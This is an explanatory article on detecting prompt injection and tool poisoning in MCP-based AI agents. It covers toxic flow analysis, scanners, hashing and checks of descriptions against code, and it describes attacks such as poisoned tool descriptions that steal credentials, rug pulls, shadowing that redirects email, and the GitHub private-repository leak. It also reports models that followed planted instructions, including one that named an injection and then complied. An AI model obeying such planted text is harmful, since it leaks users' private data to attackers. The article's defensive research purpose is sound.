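# Detecting prompt injection and tool poisoning in AI agents that use many tools

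## How planted instructions reach an agent through its tools

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop, choosing a tool, reading the result, and choosing again until it has finished a task. Tools let the agent search the web, open files, query databases, run code and send messages on a user's behalf. In a prompt injection attack, someone places instructions in text that the model will read, and the model acts on them with whatever permissions the user has given it. The term dates from 2022, when it described attacks on applications that pasted a stranger's text into a prompt. The attack can do more harm when the model has tools than when it can only write text. For example, an agent with an email tool could be tricked into sending the user's files to a stranger.

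An agent with many tools is harder to monitor than an agent with one, because text that arrives through one tool can change what the agent does with another. The harmful step may come many calls after the planted text, through a tool that is working as intended. Detecting the attack therefore often means tracing text from where it entered to the action it caused, which requires knowing how text moves through an agent.

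### The agent loop

Many of the attacks and defences published since 2025 concern the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard by which outside servers offer tools and data to an agent. Anthropic introduced it in 2024 (Granados, *MCP 2026 changes the rules*, 2026). Some MCP servers run on the user's own machine, where they can execute commands directly. Others run on a third party's computers, where the main worry is access to data, according to Beretta, Carlock and Pease. The client, which sits between the server and the model, is the program the user opens, such as a chat application or a code editor.

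The exchange, as the Model Context Protocol's *Tools* specification (2026) defines it, goes roughly like this:

1. The client asks each server which tools it offers. The server returns a list. Each entry holds a name, a description in ordinary language and a schema for the arguments. A weather tool, for instance, comes with one sentence about its purpose and a slot for the name of a city.
2. The client places these entries in the model's context, which is the text that the model receives as input. The developer's instructions and the user's request are there too.
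3. The model picks a tool and writes out a call: the tool's name plus a value for each argument.
4. The client forwards the call, the server runs it, and the client adds the result to the context.
5. The model reads the longer context and picks again, or answers the user and stops.

Tool results are supposed to influence what the model does next. In one example from the specification, a shop's tool creates a basket and returns an identifier, which the model must copy into every later call that adds an item. Clients should also pass the error text of a failed call to the model so that it can correct itself and retry. The most obvious defence, preventing tool results from influencing later calls, is therefore ruled out because the agent could not even add an item to a basket.

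The list from step 1 can also change. A server may alter its tools and notify the client, which then fetches the new descriptions.

### One stream of text

This problem resembles SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types database commands into a field on a web page and the database runs them. Developers prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which send the command and the data separately so that the database engine never interprets the data as a command.

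Language models have no equivalent, David C writes in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. A model receives a single sequence of tokens (words and fragments of words) and predicts the next token from all of them. That sequence contains the developer's rules, the user's request, the tool descriptions and the body of a web page. Developers can wrap outside content in tags or train the model to prioritize some parts of its input. These measures make the model less likely to obey planted text, but they do not enforce a boundary, and David C thinks a complete fix like the one for SQL injection may never come.

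That article offers a different comparison, the "confused deputy". This is a program with high privileges that a less privileged party tricks into using them on its behalf. A developer can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but David C calls language models "inherently confusable" and advises designers to assume that anyone who can get text into the model's input can also use its tools.

Current models ignore most crude attempts at injection. But the attacker can usually rewrite the text and try again, and a low chance of success per attempt is a weaker guarantee than the database engine gives.

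### Where the instructions can sit

The simplest case is direct injection, in which the person typing to the model is the attacker. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker puts instructions in content that the agent reads while working for someone else. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) credits Greshake and colleagues, among others, with introducing the idea, and points out that the attacker does not need access to the conversation between user and agent. The attacker only needs to place text in a web page, email, document or database record that the agent will later open. For example, a job applicant could carry out an indirect injection by hiding a line in a CV that tells the recruiter's software to approve the application.

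In tool poisoning, an attacker plants instructions in a tool's description or other metadata instead of in the content the tool returns. The name comes from *MCP Security Notification* (April 2025) by Invariant Labs, a security company now part of Snyk. Its researchers built a tool that added two numbers. The tool's description also included instructions for the model to first read the user's credential files and pass their contents in an extra argument. Cursor, a popular coding agent, followed these instructions when the researchers connected it to the tool. Cursor asked the user to confirm the call, but its dialog did not show the full argument, so the user could not see the stolen key.

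Poisoned tool descriptions are hard to filter because legitimate descriptions also contain instructions for the model. "Call this before the search tool" may be an attack or good documentation. An imperative sentence on a web page is at least a little suspicious, since web pages aren't supposed to instruct agents.

Invariant Labs also described two ways to make the attack worse. In a "rug pull", a server provides a harmless tool description until the user approves the tool, then replaces the description with a malicious one. Software package repositories have long had the same problem with packages that turn malicious in a later version. In "shadowing", one tool's description changes how the agent uses another tool. In the company's second experiment, Cursor was connected to a trusted server with an email tool and a malicious server with the adding tool. The adding tool's description contained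 a false rule that all emails had to go to a particular address, supposedly for technical reasons. Cursor then sent the user's emails to the attacker, even when the user had named another recipient.

This attack works even if the model never calls the addition tool. The loop delivers tool descriptions at step 2, before the model has picked a tool, and they stay in the context while it decides how to use every other tool. The model treats the false rule about email like any other text about email. A defence that inspects only calls to the malicious server would miss the attack, because there would be no calls to inspect.

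The current MCP specification requires clients to treat a tool's annotations, the optional fields that describe its behaviour, as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. The November 2025 version had similar wording for descriptions, and Kanellopoulos's *Tool Metadata Poisoning* quotes that version's admission that MCP "cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level." The client and its user must therefore decide which servers to trust, and the user may have decided only once, months earlier, based on a description that has since changed.

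### A web page, a private file and an email

An assistant might have tools that read web pages, read files in the user's private folder, and send email. The user asks it to summarise a supplier's page and email the summary to a colleague. An attacker has added text to that page that a browser does not display, telling any AI that reads it to include the contents of a certain file in the email and send a copy to an outside address.

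When an assistant fetches a web page containing hidden instructions to email out a file, those instructions enter its context. If the model follows them, its next call reads the file and the one after that sends the email. Each tool works correctly. The web tool returns the page, the file tool opens a file the user is allowed to open, and the mail tool sends the message it was given. A programmer who reviewed the tools one by one would find no bug, because the leak results from one agent having access to all three.

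Security researchers call the web page reader a *source*, a tool or input whose content an attacker may control. They call the email tool a *sink* because a call to it has a security-relevant effect. *Taint tracking* marks data from a source and follows the mark to see whether it reaches a sink. Such a mark is a kind of *label*, and labels can record how trusted or how confidential a piece of data is. In this example, the page would be labeled "untrusted" and the file "confidential".

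Neither label, untrusted or confidential, is alarming by itself. The user asked for an emailed summary of a web page, so the email's text will come from an untrusted source. On another day, the user might well want to send the confidential file to the colleague. An email should raise an alarm when its recipient came from the untrusted page and its body came from the confidential file.

This would be fairly mechanical to check in an ordinary program, because when a line of code copies a marked value into a new variable, the mark is copied too. A language model has no such line of code. It produces each word of the email from the whole context, and it may paraphrase or translate the file, leaving no phrase for a text search to match. No variable records why the model chose that address. A detection method can treat everything the model wrote as influenced by everything it read, which is safe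 but would also flag the innocent summary, or it can estimate the influence and accept some errors. Much of the disagreement between the published methods is over this choice.

Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025), a demonstration from May 2025, is the real counterpart of the three-tool assistant. GitHub hosts software projects in public and private repositories, and anyone can file an issue (a bug report or request) on a public one. Marco Milanta and Luca Beurer-Kellner set up an account with several private repositories and a public one that held a Pac-Man game. They connected the account to the Claude Desktop application through GitHub's official MCP server and planted instructions in an issue on the public repository. Then, acting as the user, they gave the agent a harmless request about that repository's open issues. The agent found the planted issue, fetched information from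 the private repositories, and put it into a pull request (a proposed code change) on the public one. Anyone could then read the names of the private projects, the owner's salary and a plan to move to South America.

A single server supplied the source of the malicious instructions (the issue tracker), the private data, and the sink through which the data left (the pull request). Invariant Labs said that the server's code had no flaw and that GitHub could not solve the problem by patching it. heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* explains that the agent could reach the private repositories because the server works through the user's own account. In *GitHub MCP Exploited*, the programmer and blogger Willison called the case an instance of the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to malicious instructions, and a way to send information out.

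The demonstration is poor evidence of how often such an attack would work today. Invariant Labs, which sells security tools for agents, gives no attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the agent does what the attacker wanted. The model was Claude 4 Opus, which newer models have long since replaced. Claude Desktop also asks the user to confirm each tool call by default, so an attentive user could have stopped the leak, although Invariant Labs notes that many people choose "Always Allow" and stop reviewing the calls. The demonstration is better evidence about permissions, because a newer model connected to the same account has the same access.

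In August 2025, GitHub announced a partial remedy that scans MCP tool calls involving public repositories to find credentials before they are sent out (GitHub, 2025). The scan should help with access tokens, which have recognisable formats, but it would have had little to match in the Pac-Man case, because details such as a salary or a plan to emigrate have no such format.

### Attacks in the wild

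*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang et al., 2026) is the largest public measurement so far of injection attempts outside laboratory demonstrations. The researchers searched 1.2 billion web addresses from the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, for 3,963 phrases typical of injections. They then checked the matches, partly by hand, to exclude tutorials and news articles that merely quote such phrases. This left 12,075 real injections on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000. Searches of two other internet indexes brought the total to 15,387 injections.

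About 70 per cent of these instructions were in parts of a page that browsers never display, such as HTML comments and the headers sent with the page. Site operators planted most of them on their own sites, and the usual target was a crawler or scraper. Thousands were meant to make the model reading the page produce garbage, thousands more prohibited the reuse of personal or copyrighted material, and about 1,500 were meant to promote a product or get a good review. Only 13 were meant to steal data.

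The team also tested whether the planted text works by having 13 models summarise pages containing injections from the collection, in 5,200 trials. Compliance peaked at 8 per cent, for smaller models that received the page as plain text, and fell to between 0.2 and 1.1 per cent when the input preserved the page's structure. These figures are only partly reassuring, because summarising a page is a much narrower task than running an agent with access to a mailbox, and the injections were mostly crude copies of a few templates (54 templates account for 95 per cent of cases). A search for known phrases will also miss injections with original wording.

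Google also scanned Common Crawl and published its results in April 2026. Its analysts used phrase matching, had the Gemini model classify the candidates, then reviewed the remainder by hand. They found pranks, search-engine manipulation, attempts to turn AI readers away, and a small number of amateurish attempts to steal data or delete the reader's files. The malicious category grew by 32 per cent between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google gave no absolute count, so the rise could be from a very small base. Common Crawl also leaves out most social media and anything behind a login, and neither scan could cover the email and private documents that workplace agents read.

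Security companies report a more serious threat, as one would expect, since they monitor malicious sites. Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents*, a March 2026 article from the research arm of Palo Alto Networks, says attackers are "actively" using the technique. Its best example is a scam advertisement for "military glasses" with hidden text meant to make an AI ad reviewer approve it, though Unit 42 says it knows of no confirmed case in which this fooled a deployed reviewer. Mascellino's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* reported in July 2026 that the security firm Zscaler had found sites with hidden text meant to push agents into making cryptocurrency payments.

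Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground* describes what criminals sell each other, which a crawl of the web cannot show. Subscriptions from about $150 a month offer tools that generate injections for emails, PDF files, calendar invitations and web pages. The calendar version is the worst, since some calendars add invitations automatically and an assistant may summarise one before the user has accepted it. But the advertisements don't show that anyone has been harmed, and Proofpoint acknowledges that most reporting on the subject still comes from researchers rather than from observed exploitation.

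The sweeps found many injection attempts on the open web, but nearly all were clumsy and very few targeted data. These results don't show that agents with many tools are safe, because the sweeps counted planted text rather than compromised agents. Evidence of a successful attack on a company's assistant would be in that company's records, which crawlers don't reach.

### Where one can look

A defender can look for this kind of attack at several times, and each offers different evidence. Before installation, a person or a program can read the tool descriptions for hidden instructions. Invariant Labs recommends storing a hash (a short fingerprint) of the text so that any later change can be detected. A defender can also see, before the example assistant has read any pages, that its tools combine a source, private data and a sink. Invariant Labs (2025) later automated this check as "toxic flow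 analysis". At this stage, however, nobody can inspect the web pages that the assistant will open in the future.

The next place to look is the agent's own code, which determines which results go into which prompt, whether an email waits for the user's approval, and what the agent saves to memory for later sessions. Developers can read the code for dangerous routes or run the agent against harmless test injections. Reading the code shows which routes are open, but not which of them the model will take in a given run.

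During a run, the actual text is available, so a program between the model and its tools can examine each result as it arrives, label it, and hold back a suspicious email. Information-flow control does this with rules based on the labels of the data behind an action. This is the last chance to prevent a leak, and the check must be fast and accurate enough that people leave it on.

After an incident, an investigator works from the execution log, which records the agent's requests, tool calls, results and, where the system keeps it, written reasoning. The investigator traces back from the harmful call to the injection point, the entry at which the planted text first reached the agent. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of such records, lists instructions, retrieved documents, memory operations and messages between agents among the things a full trace should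 hold. Many logs hold less, which can prevent an investigator from finding the source of a shadowing attack. The log of calls would show a trusted email tool sending messages to a strange address, but it would not show the adding tool whose description held the planted text, because the agent never called that tool. The planted text is missing from the record unless the client also saved the tool descriptions as they stood that day.

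## Mapping which tool combinations are dangerous

The best-known method for finding dangerous combinations of an agent's tools is toxic flow analysis, which Invariant Labs published in July 2025. A toxic flow is a sequence of tool calls that an attacker could use to do harm even though each tool is harmless by itself. The method mainly looks for a pattern that Willison had named six weeks earlier.

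### The lethal trifecta

In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) warned users against combining private data, untrusted content and a way to communicate externally in one agent. Removing any one of the three prevents an attacker from stealing data through planted instructions.

Willison doesn't think filters are a substitute for avoiding dangerous combinations. Some vendors advertise products that catch 95 per cent of attacks, which he calls "very much a failing grade" in web security. Vendors fixed most earlier exploits of this kind by blocking the route through which data was sent out, but a user who combines tools from several MCP servers has no vendor to do that for them.

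The trifecta only describes data theft. An attacker who uses a malicious page to make an agent delete files or send money needs no private data. Invariant Labs' *Issue Code Reference* therefore defines a second pattern, the "destructive toxic flow", which needs only an untrusted source and a tool that can do irreversible damage. Neither pattern covers a page that gets the agent to recommend a product, since that attack works only through the agent's answer to its user.

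Both patterns also define an untrusted tool by its output. The poisoned adding tool from the previous section returns a harmless sum, so it would not count as untrusted, even though its description contains the attack. Invariant Labs' scanner has separate checks for planted text in descriptions.

### From a list of tools to a score

The analysis goes roughly like this:

1. List the tools on every server connected to the agent.
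2. Mark each tool. Could an attacker control what it returns? Does it expose private data? Can it send data out?
3. Build a flow graph, which represents the sequences in which the agent could call the tools.
4. Find the sequences that join untrusted input, private data and an exit, and score them.

Snyk Labs' *Unmasking the Toxic Flow Analysis* (2025) groups these into two steps, building the graph and then scoring what it contains. Neither company's announcement gives a formula for the score. Snyk's *Understanding Toxic Flows in MCP and the Hidden Risk of AI-Native Systems* later listed some factors: how sensitive the data is, how easy the path is to exploit, how much the agent can access, and where the data would end up. A path from production secrets to an arbitrary web address should rank above a path from non-sensitive metadata to an internal system. Without published weights, two teams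 could rank the same paths differently.

For a single agent, the graph does little to narrow down which tool combinations are dangerous. An ordinary program's code determines which function can follow which, but an agent's model may call any tool after any other, so a cautious graph links every tool to every other tool. *ACaM* (Santra, Kirat and colleagues, 2026), a method for deriving an agent's capabilities from its code, makes the same worst-case assumption that once a tool's output has reached the model, every tool the model can call might receive it. Searching for a path then only checks whether the agent has at least one tool of each kind. The graph is more useful when several agents share the work and each has only some of the tools.

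### An example with 20 tools

Invariant Labs points out that an agent might use any combination of its tools in a run, so an analyst must consider every subset of them. With 20 tools there are 2^20 = 1,048,576 subsets, and each additional tool doubles the number.

Marking each tool by what it can do makes the review manageable. Suppose that, of an agent's 20 tools, 6 return text an attacker might control, 5 read private data, 4 can send data out, and the other 5 (such as a calculator and a clock) do none of these. No tool has two roles. A leak needs one tool from each of the first three groups, so there are 6 × 5 × 4 = 120 triples to review. The reviewer can ignore larger subsets, because any that could leak data contain at least one of these triples. Checking every subset would also be a poor way to find dangerous combinations, since 937,440 of the 1,048,576 subsets (89 per cent) contain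 a triple.

The same three tools are dangerous even if the one that brings in the planted text doesn't run first. If the agent has already read a private file when it encounters the planted text, the attacker only needs to make it send the contents out.

Removing one exit leaves 6 × 5 × 3 = 90 triples, 30 fewer than before. Removing one reader of private data would eliminate 24, and removing one untrusted source would eliminate 20, so cutting from the smallest group reduces review work the most. Risk may not fall by the same proportion, because an attacker needs only one triple that works, and an agent with 90 triples may be as easy to steal data from as an agent with 120.

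The developer can bring the count to zero only by removing a whole role. One way is to split the job between two agents that don't pass text to each other, one that reads the web and sends messages and another that reads private files and cannot send anything. Another way is to switch off a whole group of exits. GitHub's read-only mode does this for tools that write to GitHub, such as the one that opened the pull request in the Pac-Man demonstration. About 17 per cent of users turn on read-only mode, according to a March post on the Model Context Protocol (2026) blog.

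### Who assigns the marks

MCP lets server authors, who know their tools best, add optional hints that a tool is read-only, destructive, safe to repeat, or "open-world", meaning that it deals with outside entities. But many servers omit the hints and a malicious server can falsify them, as the Model Context Protocol post acknowledges. The hints also fit the trifecta badly, because none of them covers private data and "open-world" doesn't distinguish tools that read from outside sources from tools that send data out. By default, the specification treats a tool without hints as the worst case, so a client that followed it strictly would flag many harmless tools. As of March 2026, a proposal from GitHub and OpenAI for trust and sensitivity annotations was still a draft.

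A language model can instead assign the marks by reading the tool descriptions. Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Parasites in the Toolchain*, tried this on 12,230 tools from 1,360 MCP servers, using the same three roles. They compared the model's marks with labels from three human reviewers. Precision (the share of the model's marks that were right) was 85.5 per cent, and recall (the share of the correct marks that the model found) was 98.0 per cent. Recall was lowest, at 95.8 per cent, for tools that read private data. These figures may be too high, because the reviewers saw the model's answer and reasoning before choosing their labels.

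Server authors' hints and model-written marks both fail if the tool's description is false. Santra and colleagues give the example of a weather tool that returns a forecast but also reads a credentials file and sends the contents out with its web request. Nothing in its description suggests that it touches private data. Earlier studies they cite found mismatches between description and code in 10 to 13 per cent of cases. Their own method takes the marks from the source code, so it works only when the analyst has that code, and users of a remote server often don't.

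Some marks also depend on the deployment, so someone who knows the system has to assign them. A company wiki is a trusted source if only a few employees can edit it, and much less so if customers can. "External" might mean outside the company's network or outside the user's own machine.

### Tools with more than one role

A tool that both reads and writes should get every mark that applies to it. Invariant Labs' reference allows one tool to be the untrusted source, the private reader and the exit at once. Zhao and colleagues ran the tools they had flagged and confirmed that 19 had more than one role, including two that had all three. One of those two ran arbitrary commands, so it could fetch a page, read a file and upload the contents. An agent with a tool like this can leak data without any other tool, so reviewing its 120 triples would be mostly wasted effort.

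Exits are the easiest role to overlook. Willison counts any tool that can make a web request, load an image or give the user a link to click. Snyk adds the agent's own reply when its recipient is untrusted. The web page reader in the previous section's three-tool assistant is therefore an exit as well as a source. The address it requests could carry stolen text to the attacker's server, so removing the email tool would not make the assistant safe.

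A tool that fills two roles also changes the number of combinations. Suppose one of the six sources in the 20-tool example reads the user's inbox. Strangers can write to an inbox and its contents are private, so the agent now has six readers of private data and 6 × 6 × 4 = 144 ways to fill the three roles. In four of these, the inbox reader fills two roles, so the leak needs only that tool and an exit. Those four pairs are a sensible place to start the review.

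### Run-time data, memory and skills

Invariant Labs describes toxic flow analysis as a hybrid approach that can add data from agents in production to the static list of tools. This data would show which tools the agent calls together, helping a team decide which paths to fix first. However, a path's absence from the data is a bad reason to delete it from the map, because an attack may take a route that no ordinary task uses.

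The July 2025 announcement doesn't cover memory, which can connect tools that the agent never uses in the same session. An agent might read a malicious page on Monday, save a note about it, and read the note on Friday when it has different tools. The tool that reads memory therefore needs an "untrusted" mark if untrusted text can get into memory.

Santra and colleagues include such channels by treating files, databases and shared variables as links between tools. In their example, one tool fetches the news and stores its access token in shared session data. Another tool, meant to synchronise the user's preferences, sends all of that data to a preferences server. The token leaks without any planted instruction, and nothing in either tool's description suggests that it would.

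Agent skills raise similar problems. A skill is a package of instructions, scripts and other files that an agent loads when a task requires it. Its instructions enter the model's context like a tool description, and its scripts can read or send data like a tool, so both need marks. *Toxic flow analysis for AI* (2025), an entry in the technology consultancy Thoughtworks' review of new techniques, warned in an April 2026 update of skills that look useful but contain hidden instructions to steal data.

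Skills that each pass a security review can also be dangerous in combination. *Detecting Insecure Compositions of Clean Agent Skills via Capability-Flow Graph Analysis* (Li, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes one skill that inspects GitLab projects and another that installs and runs software. Instructions in a public GitLab issue could lead an agent using the first skill to run the attacker's code with the second.

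### Does anything travel along the path?

A path on the map means the agent could make those calls, but planted text may not get it to do so. Zhao and colleagues built ten chains from real MCP tools and tried each ten times in Cursor, which they set to run without asking for confirmation. Nine chains leaked data at least once, but only 36 of the 100 trials succeeded. The chain that never worked joined a web scraper, a work-planning tool and a tool for publishing music collections, and the researchers found it hard to get the model to use these together.

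Whether an attack succeeds also depends on the model. When the team tried one chain on several models, the attack never worked against GPT-5 or Claude 4.5 Sonnet but usually worked against DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. These are all 2025 models that newer ones have overtaken, but the map of the tools would be the same for each of them.

Li and colleagues measured how many paths are real when a map relies on marks alone. Their baseline, modelled on a skill auditor called SkillProbe, linked any skill with a risky output to any skill with a risky input. It produced 829,462 links among 1,062 popular skills. The researchers attacked a random sample of 500 links on three agent frameworks, and 16.5 per cent of the tests succeeded. Their own program, KnotScryer, also checks that the agent can see the first skill's output and can supply the second skill's input. It found 612 chains among 13,598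 skills, and 85.6 per cent of attack tests on these chains succeeded with the same model.

This result favours the stricter map, but that map may also miss many combinations that work. On the same 1,062 popular skills, KnotScryer reported 13 chains, while the baseline reported 829,462. The baseline's success rate varied from 1.6 per cent on one framework to 40.8 per cent on another. If the sample was representative, about 13,000 of the baseline's chains would work even at the lower rate, so the stricter map left out thousands. Li and colleagues don't claim to find every chain. A short list like theirs is more useful than a long one for deciding what to fix first, but it is weaker evidence that an agent is safe to connect to medical records.

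Reviewers at least see false alarms, but they get no warning when a missing mark hides paths. If the person or program assigning marks misses one of the four exits in the 20-tool example, 30 triples disappear from the map. Removing that exit would have eliminated the same 30 triples, but when the exit is only unmarked, the agent can still use it.

The map also goes out of date. Connecting a fifth exit adds 30 triples, and an MCP server can change its tools after the analysis. Snyk advises teams to update the graph and repeat the analysis as tools and configurations change.

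### Accuracy and adoption

Nobody appears to have published an independent measurement of toxic flow analysis. Invariant Labs presents the GitHub attack as an example of what the method can detect, but gives no error rates. Zhao, Li and their colleagues tested similar marks, but in different programs. *Agent Smith in Action* (2026) instead uses a scanner called SCAN-MCP, which analyses the tools' code. The scanner reported 20 dangerous tool chains in a sample of 100 MCP servers, and 19 of them worked when the researchers ran them in a sandbox. This result is encouraging for code-based maps, but it doesn't show how many chains the scanner missed.

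Invariant Labs released toxic flow analysis as a preview in its MCP-scan program, and Snyk, which bought the company in 2025, now includes it in a scanner called Agent Scan. In November 2025, Thoughtworks listed the technique under "Assess", its category for things worth exploring, and described it as "still in its early stages". Thoughtworks kept it in that category in its April 2026 update but strongly encouraged teams working with agents to use it. Neither Snyk nor Thoughtworks says how many teams use it.

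## Checking the text that tools supply

A map of dangerous tool combinations is only as accurate as the tool descriptions it is based on, and an attacker may have written some of them. A client can check descriptions when it first connects to a server and again whenever they change. It can also check what the tools return while the agent works. How much these checks help depends on the model, because some recent models ignore or refuse most poisoned descriptions on their own.

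### How often poisoned descriptions work

*MCPTox* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) was the first large benchmark of tool poisoning. It used 353 tools from 45 real MCP servers to build 1,348 test cases, each pairing a harmless request with a poisoned tool. The poisoned tool's description told the model to misuse one of the server's legitimate tools, for example by reading a private key before creating a file. The poisoned tool itself never ran, and an attack counted as a success only if the model called the legitimate tool as the attacker wanted.

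The attacks succeeded 36.5 per cent of the time on average across 20 model settings, and 72.8 per cent of the time against OpenAI's o1-mini. They worked best when they changed one argument of a call the user wanted anyway, such as the recipient of an email. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused more often than any other model, but still in under 3 per cent of cases. Larger models and models with reasoning switched on were often more vulnerable, which Wang and colleagues attribute to their better instruction-following.

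These were all models from 2025 or earlier, and a broader test from July 2026 had more mixed results. In *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, Shaikh and Montaruli (2026) tested 18 models in 12 agent frameworks, which are code libraries that connect a model to its tools and run the loop in which it calls them. (One of the 12 was OpenAI's plain programming interface, included for comparison.) With 45 attack scenarios, this made 9,720 combinations. Each agent had a legitimate server with tools for files and web requests, a malicious server, and a folder containing a planted secret. The researchers gave the agent a harmless task, then checked its tool calls for signs that it had obeyed the attacker. They also logged anything that reached a server standing in for the attacker's.

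None of the frameworks inspected the tool descriptions, and the attacks succeeded in 22.9 per cent of the runs that produced a result. The secret reached the attacker's server in only 255 of the 2,113 successful runs. That number understates the danger, because in 1,067 of the other successful runs the agent called a tool on the malicious server that only recorded the call, whereas a real attacker's tool would have acted on it.

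The model mattered much more than the framework. Attack success rates ran from 0.4 per cent for Claude Fable 5 to 49.7 per cent for Amazon Nova Pro, with Claude Opus 4.8 at 1.5 per cent and GPT-5.5 at 12.4 per cent. Nine of the 12 frameworks fell between 23.4 and 26.1 per cent. Pydantic AI did better, at 16.6 per cent, but more or less by accident, because it rejects any tool whose name is already taken and 14 of the scenarios reused a name.

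Claude Opus 4.8 explicitly refused 223 times in 530 runs, citing the poisoned description when it did, which is a big change from the 2025 models. But a model that recognises an attack may still follow it. In 4 of its 10 failures, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote that the text was a prompt injection and then made the call anyway.

In MCPTox, 70.9 per cent of attacks on DeepSeek-R1 succeeded, compared with 3.6 per cent in the later study by Shaikh and Montaruli. Differences in the attacks and set-ups may explain some of the gap. Shaikh and Montaruli also didn't measure how often each model completes ordinary tasks in these frameworks, so a model could score well just by making few tool calls. Their attacks use published techniques, which may have been in newer models' training data.

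*WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* (2026) gives less reason for optimism about newer models, which may refuse to send a stranger a password but still pick the wrong tool. It measures how often models call malicious tools under WebMCP, a related scheme in which web pages offer tools to an agent. Two of the attacks relied only on the tool being in the list. On average, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash called the malicious tool in 94 per cent of trials for one of these attacks and 100 per cent for the other, about as often as older models had. Of the five attacks that relied on the wording of the tool's description, three worked less often on the newer models and two worked equally often.

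Framework developers mostly regard these checks as someone else's responsibility. Shaikh and Montaruli sent five reports to four organisations, which rejected all five. LangChain replied that its library should pass on the information exactly as the server supplies it. Microsoft replied that the documentation for its AutoGen framework already describes MCP servers as trusted. The user, or the company that deploys the agent, therefore has to add the checks.

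### Scanning descriptions for hidden instructions

The best-known scanner is MCP-Scan, which Snyk now distributes as Agent Scan. According to Invariant Labs' *Introducing MCP-Scan* (2025), it works roughly like this:

1. It reads the configuration files of agents such as Cursor and Claude Desktop to find out which MCP servers they use.
2. It connects to each server and fetches the tool descriptions.
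3. It runs some checks on the user's machine and sends the tool names and descriptions to the company's own servers, where models look for injections.

According to its list of issue codes, Invariant Labs' scanner reports an issue if a tool's description contains an injection, interferes with the agent's course of action, or refers to a tool on another server. The last rule targets shadowing. A tool for adding numbers, for example, has no reason to mention another server's email tool. Words such as "ignore", "crucial" and "important" produce only a warning, presumably because honest authors use them too.

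A scanner can also search by character code for hidden characters, which take up no space on a screen. A person reading the description won't see them, but they still reach the model. The check takes almost no computation, though it may not stop many attacks, since the scenario that relied on Unicode encoding failed in all 209 runs of Shaikh and Montaruli's tests.

Snyk's *How to Detect Tool Poisoning in MCP Server Security* (2025) gives the example of a server that looks up JavaScript packages. One tool's description is a single harmless sentence. The other tool's description contains instructions for the model to find an access token in a settings file and send it to an outside address, supposedly to get better search results. MCP-Scan flagged the second description as an injection. The first tool's code has a security hole that could let an attacker run commands, but a check on descriptions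 can't find it.

The scan itself carries a risk because, to get the descriptions from a server that runs on the user's machine, the scanner has to start that server by running whatever command the configuration file contains. Agent Scan shows the user each command and asks for consent first, and Snyk recommends scanning unfamiliar servers inside a sandbox. Companies with confidential tools may also object to sending the tools' descriptions to Snyk.

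Neither company's announcement gives a detection rate. The closest available figure comes from Shaikh and Montaruli, who tested their own pattern-matching scanner. It flagged any description that contained a command involving tools or web addresses, included encoded text, or exceeded 500 characters. It caught 20 of the 45 attack scenarios and wrongly flagged 9 of 125 harmless descriptions, or 7.2 per cent. All 20 catches came from the check for commands, and the other two checks added only false alarms. In the 25 scenarios it missed, the planted text was either outside the description or not worded as a plain command.

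At that rate, scanning an agent's 20 harmless tools would produce one or two false alarms, which a careful user could review by hand. Six of the nine false alarms came from descriptions that mentioned another tool on the same server, such as advice to use a newer version instead. MCP-Scan's rule covers only mentions of tools on other servers, so it should avoid most of these. The missed attacks are a bigger problem than the false alarms. A scanner that also uses a language model should catch more attacks than pattern matching does, but this test doesn't show how many.

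### Detecting later changes with a hash

A scan covers only the description that the server supplied at that moment. To catch a later rug pull, the client can store a cryptographic hash of that description. A hash is a short string computed from a text of any length. The same text always gives the same hash, changing one character gives a different hash, and finding a second text with the same hash is practically impossible.

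When the user approves a tool, the client saves a hash of its description. Each time the client fetches the description again, it computes a new hash and compares it with the saved one. If the hashes differ, the client can block the tool until the user has reviewed the new version. MCP-Scan calls this feature "tool pinning". Shaikh and Montaruli recommend hashing the argument schema as well, since the model reads that too. The client should compare hashes at every fetch, not only when the server announces a change, because a malicious server could change the text without announcing it.

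A hash only detects changes, so it cannot help if the description was already poisoned when the user first approved it. The client would save the hash of the poisoned text, and every later comparison would match. In Invariant Labs' experiment with the adding tool, the planted instructions were there from the start, so a hash would not have detected them.

Hashing has two other limits. The hash covers a tool's description but not its behaviour, so a server can change the code without changing the hash. Honest developers also update their descriptions, and each update triggers the same alert as an attack, so hashing doesn't protect a user who approves every update without reading it.

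### Comparing the description with the code

If a tool's description instructs the model to read a private key before adding two numbers, but the code only adds the numbers, the tool doesn't need the key. A scanner can check whether such a requirement is genuine only if it reads the code as well as the description.

*Aligning Tool Descriptions and Implementations to Detect Prompt Injections in LLM Agents* (Song, Dai and Tao, 2026) uses two prompts to a language model to check whether a tool's description matches its code. With the first prompt, the model summarises what the code does, including its side effects. With the second, it compares this summary with the description and answers whether the two match. The program treats any mismatch as an injection.

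The test set had 503 tools, 377 with poisoned descriptions and 126 harmless. Using Qwen3-14B, a small open model, the method classified 93.8 per cent of them correctly. It missed 3.5 per cent of the poisoned tools (or 4.2 per cent, based on the 16 misses in the error analysis) and wrongly flagged 12.7 per cent of the harmless ones. The paper gives no running costs, but two prompts to a model of this size should be cheap.

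Access to the code seems to reduce false alarms. Qwen3-8B flagged every poisoned tool when it saw only the descriptions, but it also flagged 91.3 per cent of the harmless ones. The same model used in the two-prompt method wrongly flagged 9.5 per cent of the harmless tools, but missed 7.4 per cent of the attacks. The method needs a reasonably capable model. Vicuna-7B, an older model, classified only 23.1 per cent of the tools correctly, partly because some tools didn't fit in its context. The checking model also reads the attacker's text, and in two cases the planted instructions disrupted its answer so badly that the program couldn't read it.

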